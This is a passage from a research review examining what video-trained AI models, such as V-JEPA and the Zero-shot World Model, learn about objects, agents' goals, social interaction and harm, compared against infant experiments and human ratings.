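The larger version trained on BabyView located points correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 62.5 per cent for the best specialised program given the same two frames. It got 89 per cent of the depth comparisons right, and the smaller version got 94 per cent. The larger version's outlines of objects overlapped with the correct ones by 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. A program trained on human-drawn outlines scored about the same, though a stronger one reached 0.62.

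To test predictions of physical events, Aw and colleagues photographed a hand moving one or two objects on a table. They gave the model the first picture, a patch showing the hand's new position and some unchanged patches along the border. In 95 per cent of trials, its prediction was closer in pixels to the actual outcome than to the first picture. V-JEPA 2 did about as well by a comparable measure in its own feature space. A version of V-JEPA 2 trained on the same children's video scored only 37 per cent, so what a model learns from this video depends heavily on its training method.

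This criterion is lenient because a prediction can pass with the object in slightly the wrong place. A stricter measure is how much of the difference between the starting picture and the real outcome the prediction captures. Based on the model's predicted motion, the score was 0.93 when the hand moved a single object and 0.74 when it moved the bottom object of a stack.

Another version learned from 132 hours of film of one child, from 9 to 30 months old, and performed about as well on most tasks. It did so even when it saw the recordings only once and in order of the child's age, with clips shuffled within each day. This removes the main objection to comparing V-JEPA with a child, which is that V-JEPA needs thousands of repetitions.

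The Zero-shot World Model's results don't refute Su and colleagues, however, because it was tested differently. It sees only two frames, so its results can't show whether it keeps track of a ball behind a screen, which was V-JEPA's greatest success. It predicts well how objects push and carry each other, where V-JEPA was weakest. It also predicts pixels, so VideoMAEv2's failure doesn't mean that a model has to predict features to learn about objects. When Aw and colleagues hid equal parts of both frames, their model got much worse at all three tasks in the list.

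The model learns its weights from unlabelled film, but researchers wrote the procedure that treats whatever moves together as one object. Aw and colleagues accept this and suggest that evolution may have given infants similar procedures, while the content comes from experience. Their results are therefore evidence against infants being born with a lot of knowledge about objects, but not against their being born with ways of using what they learn. The model's success also doesn't depend entirely on the procedures. When the researchers simply matched patches by the similarity of their features, the smaller version still got 87 per cent of the depth comparisons right.

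### The heads that follow the hand

Aw and colleagues also looked at how the model predicts where an object will go. The model's *attention heads* set how much each patch draws on every other patch. In the deeper layers, patches on the moving object drew more on the hand than on the border or on random patches, and several heads did this consistently. Aw and colleagues describe the hand as the causal agent, but they call attention weights an indirect measure and say further work is needed to show whether these heads affect the prediction.

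A simpler reason to doubt that the heads detect agents is that the hand patch was the only part of the second frame that revealed any movement. The border patches had not changed, and the random ones were hidden. A network that had learned only to use the most informative patch would also draw on the hand.

In a small preliminary test, the researchers left out the hand and moved one object directly into another. The model predicted that a heavy object would push a light one along, and that a light object would stop against a heavy one. So it can treat a moving dumbbell as a cause, as it does a moving hand. These tests don't show that the model distinguishes agents, which move themselves, from objects that something else moves. Woodward's experiment with the rod suggests checking this by replacing the hand with a stick that makes the same movement and seeing whether the same heads follow it.

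### Two challenges from November 2026

A model can predict that unsupported things fall without being able to detect whether a particular box has enough support. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *The Flip Test*, using pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes. In one pair, a box stands on a desk with its centre of mass 2.9 centimetres inside the edge in one picture and 2.9 centimetres beyond it in the other. The first box stays and the second falls. The researchers gave each picture to 11 video generators with a neutral text prompt, and two other AI models judged what happened in the videos.

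A generator solved a pair only if it got both outcomes right, so guessing would solve 25 per cent of pairs. The best generator, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 31.3 per cent of the realistic pairs and 5.3 per cent of the simulated ones, or 18.3 per cent on average. Unclear videos and disagreements between the judges counted as failures, which makes scores below chance less surprising. The more informative result is that, among pairs with clear videos, the generators showed the same outcome for both pictures in 72 per cent of the realistic pairs and 89 per cent of the simulated ones.

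Luo and colleagues then moved the objects in equal steps, only one of which changed the true outcome. The generators changed their prediction about as often at the other steps as at the decisive one. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in words, changed its answer at 61 per cent of the decisive steps and 15 per cent of the others, so the pictures contained the necessary information. When the prompt stated the correct outcome, the best generator's score rose from 18.3 to 73.7 per cent, so it had more difficulty working out what would happen than drawing it.

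The generators follow written prompts, so they too have learned from human descriptions, and their failure is poor evidence about what raw video can teach. We also can't safely credit the vision-language model's success to what it learned from text, because the generators learned from text as well and the two kinds of model differ in many other ways.

Luo and colleagues' results chiefly weaken the idea that a generator understands physics because its videos look realistic. Their study did not test V-JEPA or the Zero-shot World Model, but it also suggests a limit to what V-JEPA's 98 per cent on support shows. A model could pass that test by giving a high error to anything left hanging in mid-air, even if it could not tell which of two boxes near an edge will fall. The Zero-shot World Model has passed an easier test that is closer to a flip test. It predicted that a pushed object would move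 another one in its way, and that an object standing apart would stay almost still.

The other challenge applies to V-JEPA directly. A film's score averages the error over the whole picture, so a model could get a pair right because of errors unrelated to the impossible event. Xu and Cai (*Probing Where Surprise Happens*, 2026) marked where and when the two films in each pair differ, and compared the errors only there.

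They first tested a V-JEPA model at an early stage of training on BabyView, using 150 pairs from the Physical Concepts set. It got 66 pairs right by the usual score, but in 19 of these the error at the marked place pointed the wrong way. In another 24 pairs, only the error at the marked place pointed the right way. The two methods disagreed on 43 of the 150 pairs.

The SAYCam model's score fell the most under this check, from about 80 per cent to 54 for continuous paths, so its apparent success had come largely from other parts of the picture. The large original V-JEPA's score on the same property rose from about 68 to 73 per cent, which makes its grasp of continuity more credible. On whether objects keep their direction of motion, all four models that Xu and Cai compared scored below 50 per cent by either method.

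An error outside the marked area may still be relevant, because the encoder uses the whole clip to compute the numbers for each piece, so a vanished ball can change the numbers for the table around it. Still, the 98 per cent result on IntPhys is based on errors averaged over the whole picture, and it would be useful to see the local scores as well.

### What changes when the question is about a goal

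Researchers can check a prediction error about an object against the picture. If a ball vanishes, Xu and Cai can outline the place where it should be. But a goal is never visible in a frame. A hand above a ball looks the same whether the person wants the ball or is about to push it aside to reach the bear behind it.

Prediction error can still reveal something about what a model has learned about goals, but only through its predictions of what the agent does next, and every option may be physically possible. In Gergely and Csibra's animation, the circle still jumps after the barrier is removed, which breaks no law of physics. A model's error might be larger for the jump than for the straight path because the model has learned that agents don't waste effort, or because curved paths are harder to predict. To find out which, researchers need the same control as with infants, in which the circle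 has jumped from the start with no barrier in its way. Without such controls, V-JEPA's results on social scenes are harder to interpret than its results on vanishing balls.

Predicting physical events may not require a grasp of harm either. A model that has learned about support may predict that a boy pushed past the edge of a wall will fall, but it could predict in the same way that a sack of flour will fall.

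One version of V-JEPA 2 has been used to pursue goals. Assran and colleagues trained it further on less than 62 hours of robot video, with records of the robots' movements, and used it to make robot arms pick up objects and put them down elsewhere. The model predicts what each possible movement would lead to, and a program uses these predictions to plan towards a picture of the desired result. The goal is visible in a frame only because people supplied this picture, and someone watching the arm would have to infer the goal from its movements.

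## Video-trained models tested on agents and goals

Researchers have also tested whether video-trained models can infer an agent's goals, using cartoons based on the infant experiments and short clips of real people. The models easily learn that agents take short routes. They are less reliable at identifying what a particular agent wants, and worse still when the answer depends on which agent is acting or what that agent has seen. A modest number of human judgements about which scenes are alike can considerably improve a video model's grasp of social scenes.

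### A benchmark made from infant experiments

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, turned the infant experiments into a test for machines. Each episode consists of nine short films of simple shapes moving around a floor plan seen from above. The first eight, called familiarisation trials, show how an agent usually behaves. In the ninth, it does something that either fits this behaviour or doesn't. A model passes if its prediction error is larger for the unexpected act, so guessing would score 50 per cent. There are five sets of tasks:

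- *Preference.* An agent keeps going to the same one of two objects, in roughly the same place. Then the objects swap places, like Woodward's toys, and the agent should follow its object.
- *Multiple agents.* One agent shows a preference and then a newcomer appears. It should be less surprising if the newcomer picks the other object than if the first agent does.
- *Inaccessible goals.* Walls close off the preferred object. The agent's going to the other one should now be less surprising than when it could reach both.
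- *Instrumental actions.* An agent fetches a key to remove a green barrier around its goal. When the barrier is no longer in the way, the agent should ignore the key.
- *Efficiency.* An agent goes round a wall to reach an object. When the wall disappears or moves, the agent should take the new shortest route. If an agent has made pointless detours from the start, another detour should be less surprising.

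The unexpected ending usually looks more like the earlier films than the expected one does, so a model that only compares pictures will tend to get the answer wrong.

The benchmark comes with 28,000 training episodes, in which agents always behave as expected. No episode shows the whole skill that a test requires. In some episodes, an agent chooses consistently between two objects right beside it, and in others, it travels around walls to reach a single object. A model has to combine what it learns from both kinds of episode to pass the preference test.

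The films have no captions, but programmers wrote every movement in them. An agent sticks to one object because somebody decided that agents have preferences. Scripting the movements is a strong version of the fourth route on the earlier list, the choice of what to film, and it probably makes goals much easier to find than in ordinary video.

### What eleven-month-olds and the first models expected

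Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed films from the benchmark to eleven-month-olds over video calls and measured how long they looked at each ending. They split the efficiency set in two, which made six tasks, and tested between 47 and 49 infants on each. The infants looked longer when the agent went to the other object after the swap, and when a previously efficient agent took a needless detour. Both results repeated those of a smaller experiment with 24 infants per task. The preference result was barely statistically significant in both experiments (p = 0.040 and p = 0.049), but it agrees with Woodward's findings.

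On the other four tasks, the infants showed no reliable difference. The newcomer appeared only in the expected ending, so its novelty may have attracted their attention. The infants had also never used a key like the one in the films, which may have mattered because earlier studies found that infants understand unfamiliar tools better after handling them. The results don't show that infants lack these ideas, but they also don't provide a standard for machines to match.

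Stojnić and colleagues also conclude that infants expect agents to be efficient in new surroundings, even agents that have wasted effort before. The evidence for this is thin. Infants did not look reliably longer at a detour by an agent that had always made them. The conclusion rests on finding no reliable difference between infants' reactions to this agent and to the efficient one.

The researchers compared the infants with three neural networks trained on the benchmark's films. One predicted the next frame, and the other two predicted the agent's next movement from the pictures and a record of its past movements. On the full benchmark, all three predicted efficient routes very well, scoring between 93 and 99 per cent when the wall had changed and the agent repeated its old path. None passed the preference test. One scored only 26 per cent because it predicted that the agent would return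 to the old place, the mistake Woodward's swap is designed to reveal. The other two scored about 48 per cent and usually predicted that the agent would go to whichever object was closer.

Stojnić and colleagues also calculated how closely each network's surprise matched the infants' looking times across the six tasks. All three networks matched worse than a hypothetical model that is never surprised. This is weak evidence against the networks, because infants' looking times vary a lot and their average preferences are small, so the measure penalises any strong expectation, even a correct one. A program that solved the whole benchmark would probably match the infants poorly too.

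### A program that starts with the idea of a goal

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote such a program in 2022, using inverse planning. It estimates an agent's preferences and efficiency from the eight familiarisation trials and then checks the final film for three signs of something odd:

- its estimate of the agent's current goal changes sharply,
- its estimate of the agent's efficiency changes sharply, or
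- the movements are improbable given everything it has seen.

If an agent has gone to the red object eight times and now heads for the blue one, the estimate of its goal changes and the film gets a low plausibility rating. A simple classifier, tuned on synthetic examples, converts each of the three signs into a rating, and the program multiplies the ratings. The program scored 99.7 per cent on preference and at least 96 per cent on each of the five task sets.

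The program received the positions of agents, objects and walls as data, although a variant that extracted these positions from three-dimensional scenes did about as well. Its designers also built in how keys work and the rule that agents give up on objects they can't reach. Its success shows that an observer that already has the concept of wanting can learn what an agent wants from eight short films, but it doesn't show whether a learner could get that concept from film.

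### Later models that learn from the films

Two later networks did much better on preference than the first three. Both are transformers, the type of network used in large language models. Transformers can relate any part of their input to any other part. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants and Video Transformers* (Hein and Diepold, 2023) trained its network to predict both the next frame and the agent's next position. The recorded positions gave the network useful human information because they identify which shape is the agent. *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024) trained its network only to predict frames, using the original training films and some new ones.

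The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model's surprise was higher for the unexpected ending. It again splits the efficiency set in two.

| Task | First frame predictor, Gandhi and colleagues | Frames and positions, Hein and Diepold | Frames only, Li and colleagues | Goals built in, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 47.6 | 82.1 | 73.7 | 99.7 |
| Multiple agents | 50.3 | 49.1 | 50.2 | 99.2 |
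| Inaccessible goals | 74.0 | 89.8 | 78.9 | 99.7 |
| Instrumental actions | 79.9 | 92.6 | 58.9 | 98.5 |
| Efficient agent | 99.5 | 98.3 | 98.0 | 96.0 |
| Inefficient agent | 50.1 | 29.5 | 80.4 | 96.6 |

A network can therefore learn from unlabelled video that an agent will follow an object to a new place, at least in a world as orderly as this one. But none of the learned models in the table linked a preference to a particular agent. When a new agent appeared, Hein and Diepold's network drew the familiar one instead in 28 per cent of cases.

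The scores on instrumental actions show how a network can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Li and colleagues' network scored 98 per cent when the green barrier was missing but 21 per cent when it blocked the goal. The network had apparently learned that the barrier fades after a certain time, rather than when the key reaches the lock. Hein and Diepold's network often predicted that the key would vanish on the agent's first step, however far away the key was. In the training films, the key was always next to the agent.

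These networks were small and were trained only on cartoons. Hein and Diepold's network has about 770,000 weights, less than a hundredth as many as a small version of V-JEPA 2.1. The networks' failures therefore don't set a limit on what a larger model could learn from videos of people.

### Agents that are moved, mistaken or helped

Li and colleagues also created eight new tasks, which are closer to the abilities this report distinguishes. One pair tests whether a model can detect an agent. A shape either starts moving by itself or moves only after a rotating spinner hits it, and both versions show it ending up at the same one of two objects. When the objects swap places, a model should expect the shape to go to that object's new position only if it started moving by itself. The network scored 41 per cent on the self-moving version and 54 per cent on the spinner version, so it showed no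 sign of distinguishing them.

Another pair tests beliefs. An agent has always looked for an object in the room where the agent last saw it. Then a second agent moves the object to another room, either in front of the first agent or while the first agent is away. The network scored 97.5 per cent when the first agent had watched the move and 2.4 per cent when it hadn't. In both cases the network predicted that the agent would go to the object's real location, as the homesigners who failed the biscuit task expected the newcomer to act on the truth. However, the network may not have learned that the grey screens in these films block an agent's view, in which case it had no basis for predicting that the agent would look in the wrong room.

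In the last pair of tasks, one agent removes a barrier from another's path or puts one there, while a bystander does nothing. The agent whose path it was should then approach the helper rather than the bystander, or the bystander rather than the hinderer. The network scored 61 and 58 per cent. With a thousand episodes in each task, those scores are too far above 50 per cent to be luck, but they are far from reliable. Since programmers decided whom the agents approach, even a perfect score would show only that a model had learned the programmed pattern, not that it favoured the helper.

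### When captions work better than the clips

Researchers can't program the people in ordinary video, so they compare models with human judgements instead. *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) used 250 three-second clips of people doing everyday things together. At least ten people had rated each clip on questions such as how close the two people in it were and whether they were communicating. For each model, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of its internal features to the ratings of 200 clips, then used that sum to predict the ratings of the other 50.

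They tested 348 image models, 8 video models and about 25 language models. The language models received at least five one-sentence descriptions of each clip, from people who had watched it, instead of the clip itself.

The language models had no advantage on spatial features: the size of the scene, the distance between the people and how far they faced each other. The best individual models for these were image models. For all the ratings of actions and social features, the best individual model was a language model. Compared by their averages, the language models' advantage was less general:

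| Rating | Language models against image models | Language models against video models |
|---|---|---|
| Acting together | Better | Better |
| Emotional intensity | Better | Better |
| Pleasantness | Better | No reliable difference |
| Communicating | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Acting on an object | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

The comparison shows that most of the vision models' features did not make it easy to tell who was in a clip and what one person was doing for another. It does not show that reading teaches more about social life than watching does, because the language model starts from a person's description of the clip, whereas the video model starts from pixels. Someone who writes "a father comforts his crying baby" has already identified the people and worked out what one is doing for the other.

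### Training a video model on human similarity judgements

Garcia and Isik (2026), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, asked whether a small amount of human judgement could close the gap. They showed the same 250 clips, three at a time, to 245 people recruited through an American university, whose average age was 19.5. Participants had to focus on what the people in the clips were doing and pick the odd one out, without having to explain their choice. This produced 49,484 choices, each marking the other two clips as more alike.

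The researchers then measured the representational similarity between people and models on 50 test clips. They ranked pairs of clips by how often people had treated them as alike, and squared the correlation between people and models to get the share of variance in the human ranking that a model explains.

People's choices are noisy, so no model could be expected to reach 1. The 368 choices used for the test covered 637 pairs of clips, and each pair came up fewer than twice on average. Garcia and Isik compared one half of the choices with the other and estimated a ceiling of 0.213.

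Before any extra training, a V-JEPA 2.1 model with 86 million weights explained 5.8% of the variance, and a V-JEPA 2 model with about 300 million explained 8.6%. The best caption embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from the descriptions, explained 13.4%. Two vision models came close, CLIP with 12.7% and X3D-M with 12.4%. CLIP had learned from images paired with text, and X3D is designed to classify videos into categories defined by people. But some other video classifiers did no better than V-JEPA 2, so learning from human words or labels doesn't guarantee a good score.

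For the extra training, Garcia and Isik used only the 24,096 choices that involved none of the test clips. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a small number of added ones, less than 2 per cent of the total. If people had judged clips i and j to be alike and k to be the odd one out, the training reduced

max{0, d(i, j) − d(i, k) + 0.2}

where d is the distance between two clips in the model. Suppose that people think a quarrel is more like a wrestling match than a lullaby, but the model puts the quarrel at a distance of 0.5 from the match and 0.4 from the lullaby. The penalty is then 0.3, and it falls to zero only when the quarrel is closer to the match by at least 0.2. From time to time, the training also took 24 clips at once and pushed the whole pattern of distances towards the human one.

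Agreement with people rose in all five models that went through the full procedure:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.086 | 0.172 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.058 | 0.165 |
| TimeSformer | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| CLIP | 0.127 | 0.156 |
| VideoMAE | 0.087 | 0.124 |

The best result, 0.172, is 81 per cent of the estimated ceiling.

### Did the judgements add anything to the captions?

People may have chosen the odd one out by describing the clips to themselves, in which case the training would have taught the models little that captions don't contain. To test this, Garcia and Isik trained another copy of V-JEPA 2.1 the same way, but with caption embeddings in place of the human judges. It reached 0.123, compared with 0.165 for the copy trained on human choices. They conclude that the improvement did not come indirectly from captions.

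That claim is too strong. The caption embeddings score only 0.134, so we shouldn't expect a model that learned to copy them to score much higher. The test also measures agreement with human choices, which favours a model trained on human choices. The caption-trained copy still scored more than twice as high as the original model.

The difference is also uncertain. For the V-JEPA 2.1 model trained on human choices, resampling the test pairs gave a range of 0.109 to 0.216, which includes both 0.123 and 0.134. The true uncertainty is probably greater because all the pairs come from the same 50 clips. The improvement over the untrained V-JEPA 2.1 is much more certain.

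There is better evidence that the choices conveyed something beyond captions. V-JEPA 2.1 explained a part of the human ranking that captions did not, and this part grew from 0.02 to 0.04. The gain is small, but a model that had only absorbed captions should not have made it. Linear probes also became better at predicting how pleasant and intense a scene was and whether one person dominated the other, although the training included no ratings of these qualities. The caption-trained copy did not reproduce these gains. Its only advantage was in predicting whether people were communicating, which captions often state outright.

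### From people to moving triangles

Garcia and Isik then tested the V-JEPA 2.1 model on PHASE, a set of animated films in which two shapes move among walls and objects. The shapes chase, follow, help or hinder each other, or act independently. They have no faces or bodies, so a model can't succeed by recognising a smile or a raised fist.

The researchers froze the model, trained a linear probe on 400 films labelled friendly, neutral or adversarial, and tested it on 100 others. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The probe was right 55 per cent of the time with the original V-JEPA 2.1 and 81 per cent with the version trained on human choices. People agree with one another about 83 per cent of the time. The improvement was greatest for adversarial films.

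Two other programs do about as well, but their designers gave them more to start with:

| Program | What it starts with | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VisualRNN | Pixels | 48% |
| V-JEPA 2.1, original | Pixels and training on video | 55% |
| SocialGNN | The exact positions and speeds of the shapes and the distances between them | 76% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 after training on human choices | Pixels, training on video and similarity judgements about other clips | 81% |
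| SIMPLE | A hand-built theory of goals and physical forces | 83% |

SIMPLE combines inverse planning with a simulation of physics. The test used only 100 films, so the margin of error on the 81 per cent runs from 72 to 87, and we can't rank the last three programs. Strikingly, though, a model working from pixels, with no built-in idea of a goal, did about as well as programs that had either exact measurements or a theory of goals.

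### Was the social information already in the video model?

Garcia and Isik think V-JEPA had already learned a good deal about social life from video, and that the human choices only made this information usable. If they are right, a model can learn much of what it needs to tell help from hostility by watching alone. But the choices may have supplied the social information themselves, in which case the study is another example of a machine taking its social categories from people.

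The probe alone can't settle this. Garcia and Isik describe the transfer to PHASE as "zero-shot", meaning that the encoder had no training on these films, but the probe learned from 400 labelled examples. No version of V-JEPA sorted the films into friendly and adversarial without a probe trained on labels. But the labels don't explain the improvement from 55 to 81 per cent, because the probes for both versions learned from the same 400 examples. The original model's 55 per cent was well above chance, which shows that it already contained some of the relevant information.

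The small amount of information in the human choices also supports Garcia and Isik. Picking one clip out of three conveys at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6. All 24,096 choices together come to less than five kilobytes, roughly two pages of plain text. That seems too little to teach a network to find two agents in a film and follow what each does to the other, so the network must have got most of that ability from video, either in its original training or from the 200 clips.

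Yet a small amount of information can be decisive. A librarian who knows every book in a collection may need only one sentence to learn that visitors want the books sorted by subject, not size. The human choices could have worked the same way, by indicating which of the many differences between clips matter to people. This explanation lies between the two and seems the most likely. On this account, V-JEPA could already represent how people and things move, but nothing in its training made hostility more important than a detail such as the colour of the curtains.

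Further experiments would test this. One would train V-JEPA on the same clips with the human choices shuffled, to see whether any extra training on clips of people helps with PHASE. Another would train a network with random weights, which has learned nothing from video, on the human choices. Garcia and Isik report neither experiment, and they don't give a PHASE score for the caption-trained copy. If that copy also reached about 80 per cent, the human choices would have no special role in the transfer.

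If people mainly supplied the emphasis on agents, goals and harm, a learner might be able to get it elsewhere. An infant, for example, has its own reasons to notice who is hostile, because other people can hurt or comfort it.

### What most vision models are missing

Part of the problem may be that vision models lack basic information about where people are and which way they face. Qin and Isik (2025) tested this in *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*. They used existing programs to estimate the three-dimensional positions of 45 points on each person's body in the same 250 clips. The resulting 270 numbers per clip predicted human ratings of whether two people were facing each other better than 99 per cent of more than 350 vision models did. They also predicted ratings of whether the two were physically doing something together better than 98 per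 cent of the models. The advantage over the average vision model was statistically reliable only for facing.

Qin and Isik reduced the 270 numbers to 12, a position and a facing direction for each person, and the correlations with human ratings fell by only 0.03 on average. When they removed depth and kept only what is visible in the flat picture, the correlations were 0.29 lower than with all the points. Without depth, two people who overlap on the screen could be embracing or standing several metres apart.

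Adding the 12 numbers to the vision models' own features improved predictions of facing for 99 per cent of models and of communicating for 92 per cent. The average correlation rose by 0.29 for facing and 0.15 for communicating. So most of these models either lack this spatial information or hold it in a form that a weighted sum can't use. Even in the program that estimates the body points, the internal features predicted the ratings poorly, although the final output predicted them well.

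Position and direction are physical facts that a learner can discover without being told about them. For instance, the Zero-shot World Model learned to judge depth from children's head-camera video. Qin and Isik's own method relies on human knowledge, since the programs they used work with a ready-made model of the human body. But in principle, a video model could close this part of the gap by learning from video.

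The distance between two people and the way they face would not be enough to recognise hostility, because two people hugging and two people wrestling may stand equally close and face each other the same way. Qin and Isik averaged each person's position over the whole clip, which discards the movement, and they did not test ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant a scene was.

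## Vision models tested on feeling and harm

To recognise harm, a model has to tell what is good for someone from what is bad for them. Researchers have hardly tested this in models trained without text. They have done more work on whether a vision model's features can predict how people feel about a picture. The features can, and models trained without labels predict these feelings about as well as models trained with them. But the researchers needed people's ratings to make the predictions, so the results don't show that any model sorts events into good and bad by itself.

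### Predicting how people feel about photographs

*The perceptual primacy of feeling* (Conwell, Graham and colleagues, 2025) tested 180 vision models, none of which had been trained to predict feelings. Its main set of pictures, OASIS, has 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes. In earlier studies, 822 people had rated how pleasant (valence) and how stirring (arousal) the photographs were, and another 751 had rated their beauty. A second set has 512 pictures of art, faces, landscapes and buildings, rated only for beauty.

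The models included 72 networks trained to name the objects in ImageNet photographs and 22 trained on photographs without labels. For each network, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of its features to the average human ratings and tested the predictions on photographs left out of the fitting. To find the share of explainable variance each network captured, they divided the squared correlation between predicted and actual ratings by the squared reliability of the ratings. For valence, the average object-recognition network reached a correlation of 0.663 and the ratings had a reliability of 0.992, so the network explained 0.663² / 0.992² = 45 per cent of the variance that a perfect predictor could explain.

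| Rating | Average correlation | Explainable variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Valence, OASIS | 0.663 | 45% |
| Arousal, OASIS | 0.688 | 51% |
| Beauty, OASIS | 0.746 | 57% |
| Beauty, second set | 0.671 | 61% |

Versions of these networks with random weights did much worse, so the networks had learned something relevant in training. But they were worst at predicting valence, the rating most relevant to harm. About 83 per cent of individual raters agreed with the average valence rating more closely than the networks did, compared with 22 per cent for arousal. The networks also predicted ratings less accurately for photographs of people than for landscapes.

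Networks trained on ImageNet with labels reached a mean correlation of 0.685 across all the ratings, almost the same as the 0.688 reached by those trained without labels. The best model trained with labels explained 73 per cent of the explainable variance and the best trained without them explained 69 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures with captions, reached 87 per cent. To test whether the captions were responsible, Conwell and colleagues compared models of the same design trained on the same pictures, with and without captions. Captions added four or five percentage points at two of the three model sizes and nothing at the third. Much of CLIP's lead may therefore come from the number and variety of its pictures. Some may also come from captions that state a feeling outright, such as "a picture of a beautiful sunset".

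### What the ratings contribute

It would be easy to conclude that these networks have a sense of what is pleasant. The procedure shows why that doesn't follow:

1. A network turns each of the 900 photographs into a list of numbers, which the researchers shorten to 5,830 if it is longer.
2. The researchers set one photograph aside and supply people's average ratings of the other 899.
3. A program finds one weight for each number, so that the weighted sums come close to those ratings.
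4. The program applies the weights to the photograph that was set aside, and the researchers repeat this for every photograph.

In the third step, the program minimises

Σ (y − w·x)² + λ‖w‖²

where x is a photograph's list of numbers, y its rating and w the weights. The second term penalises large weights. Without it, 5,830 weights could fit 899 ratings perfectly even if the ratings were random.

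The network contributes only to the first step, and pleasantness enters at the second. If the rating scale were reversed, so that funerals scored high and birthday parties low, every weight would change sign and the predictions would be just as accurate. So the fit can't show that the network treats either end of the scale as better. It also doesn't show that pleasantness is more prominent in the network than other differences between photographs, since other weights on the same kind of features predict arousal and beauty.

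The fit shows that pleasant and unpleasant photographs differ in ways the network already represents, but these may just be differences between kinds of things. If a network separates snakes from puppies, the preference for puppies can come from the human ratings used in the fit. Conwell and colleagues acknowledge that networks trained without labels may still form such categories.

Some of the useful differences may not depend on what a picture shows. *The Visual Brain Is Tuned to Having Feelings About the World* describes a model that learned from nearly 8,000 photographs using only basic features such as colour and composition. The model also predicted people's feelings about abstract paintings. But colour is unlikely to explain most of Conwell and colleagues' results, because the best predictions came from the deepest layers of their networks, which are the furthest removed from raw colour.

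People also chose and framed the photographs, including those the networks learned from. A photographer who wants to show grief moves in on the face and leaves out the car park behind it. Some collections are built around emotion. *Object-scene semantics correlation analysis for image emotion classification* describes one whose makers searched Flickr and YouTube for 24 emotions and kept tags such as "sad eyes". Conwell and colleagues used no such collection for their tests, but even without its labels, ImageNet consists of pictures somebody thought worth taking. A camera left running in a street would record far fewer striking scenes, and a network trained on that footage might be worse at separating pleasant scenes from unpleasant ones.

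### Earlier work on emotion categories

In *Emotion schemas are embedded in the human visual system*, Kragel, Reddan and colleagues (2019) adapted an object-recognition network to sort images into 11 categories of emotion that people had supplied, and validated it on more than 25,000 images and films. *Occipital-temporal cortical tuning to semantic and affective features of natural images* reports that the network's output also predicted ratings of valence and arousal for a different set of pictures.

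In *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2024) examined an object-recognition network that had not been trained on emotion. Some of its units responded most strongly to unpleasant photographs in two separate collections, and others to pleasant or neutral ones. The network had more of these units in its later layers than a network with random weights. The researchers then added a final layer and trained it on human labels to recognise unpleasant pictures. When they switched off the "unpleasant" units in the layer where this had the largest effect, the score fell from 0.62 to 0.13 out of 1 on one collection and from 0.67 to 0.41 on the other. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen units had almost no effect.

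The added layer clearly relied on those units. But Liu and colleagues had used human ratings to find the units and human labels to train the layer. The original network only named objects, and the experiment doesn't show that it grouped unpleasant things together.

### Photographs of wrongdoing and injury

A more direct test is whether a network's features separate pictures of bad things from pictures of good things before anyone fits weights to ratings. Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Inferring Offensiveness In Images From Natural Language Supervision*, ran this test on photographs that people had rated from immoral to moral. They plotted the photographs along the directions in which each network's features varied most. The moral and immoral photographs formed visibly distinct groups with CLIP, but it was unclear whether they did with an object-recognition network trained on ImageNet.

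Schramowski and Kersting also trained classifiers on 90 per cent of the photographs and tested them on the rest. A classifier that called every photograph immoral would have been right 57 per cent of the time. Linear probes on the ImageNet networks scored 78 to 82 per cent. A CLIP model with the same architecture reached 91 per cent, and the best CLIP model reached 96.

This suggests that captions help, but CLIP had also learned from far more pictures. The ImageNet networks had also learned from human input, in the form of labels, and the comparison included no network trained without labels.

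Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) note in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* that the rated images illustrate over 50 concepts, including harm, inequality and degradation. When Schramowski and Kersting ran their CLIP classifier on ImageNet, it most often flagged gas masks, guillotines and revolvers, and it also flagged hundreds of ticks and spiders. A guillotine in a museum harms nobody, so the classifier had at least partly learned which objects people associate with bad things.

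Later work relies on text even more heavily. In *Zero-shot Visual Commonsense Immorality Prediction* (2022), a CLIP-based model learned to classify sentences as moral or immoral and then applied the same classifier to images. It classified a hammer as moral and a person striking with one as immoral. That example doesn't show whether the model would classify a person hammering a nail differently. For *MoralCLIP* (2025), Condez, Tavares and Magalhães trained CLIP further on 15,000 captioned images with moral labels and compared the result only with other versions of CLIP.

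### Violence and accidents on video

Video models can learn to detect dangerous events, but people usually tell them which events count as dangerous. In *Vi-SAFE*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a program on clips labelled violent or non-violent, and it classified 88 per cent of test clips correctly.

V-JEPA 2 can help predict accidents. In *FLaRA*, Caselli, Trinci and colleagues (2026) trained it further on 1,500 dashcam clips, half of which led up to a collision or near-collision. The model predicts features of the next two seconds, and a classifier uses these to estimate whether an accident is coming. Given one clip of each kind, cut off 0.5 to 1.5 seconds before the event, the system scores the dangerous one higher about 87 per cent of the time. But the labels include near misses, which may hurt nobody, and they don't distinguish a car that hits a bollard from one that hits a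 cyclist.

Samad (2026), in *Latent Clarity*, left V-JEPA 2 unchanged and trained a second network to translate its features into those of a model that links images and text. The training used clips of crimes and normal activity, with descriptions written by a language model. The system ranked a crime clip above a normal one about 90 per cent of the time. To get a single danger score, Samad assigned each category a weight by hand: 0 for normal activity, 0.5 for shoplifting and 1 for an explosion. V-JEPA 2 supplied information about movement, while the text and the weights determined what counted as dangerous.

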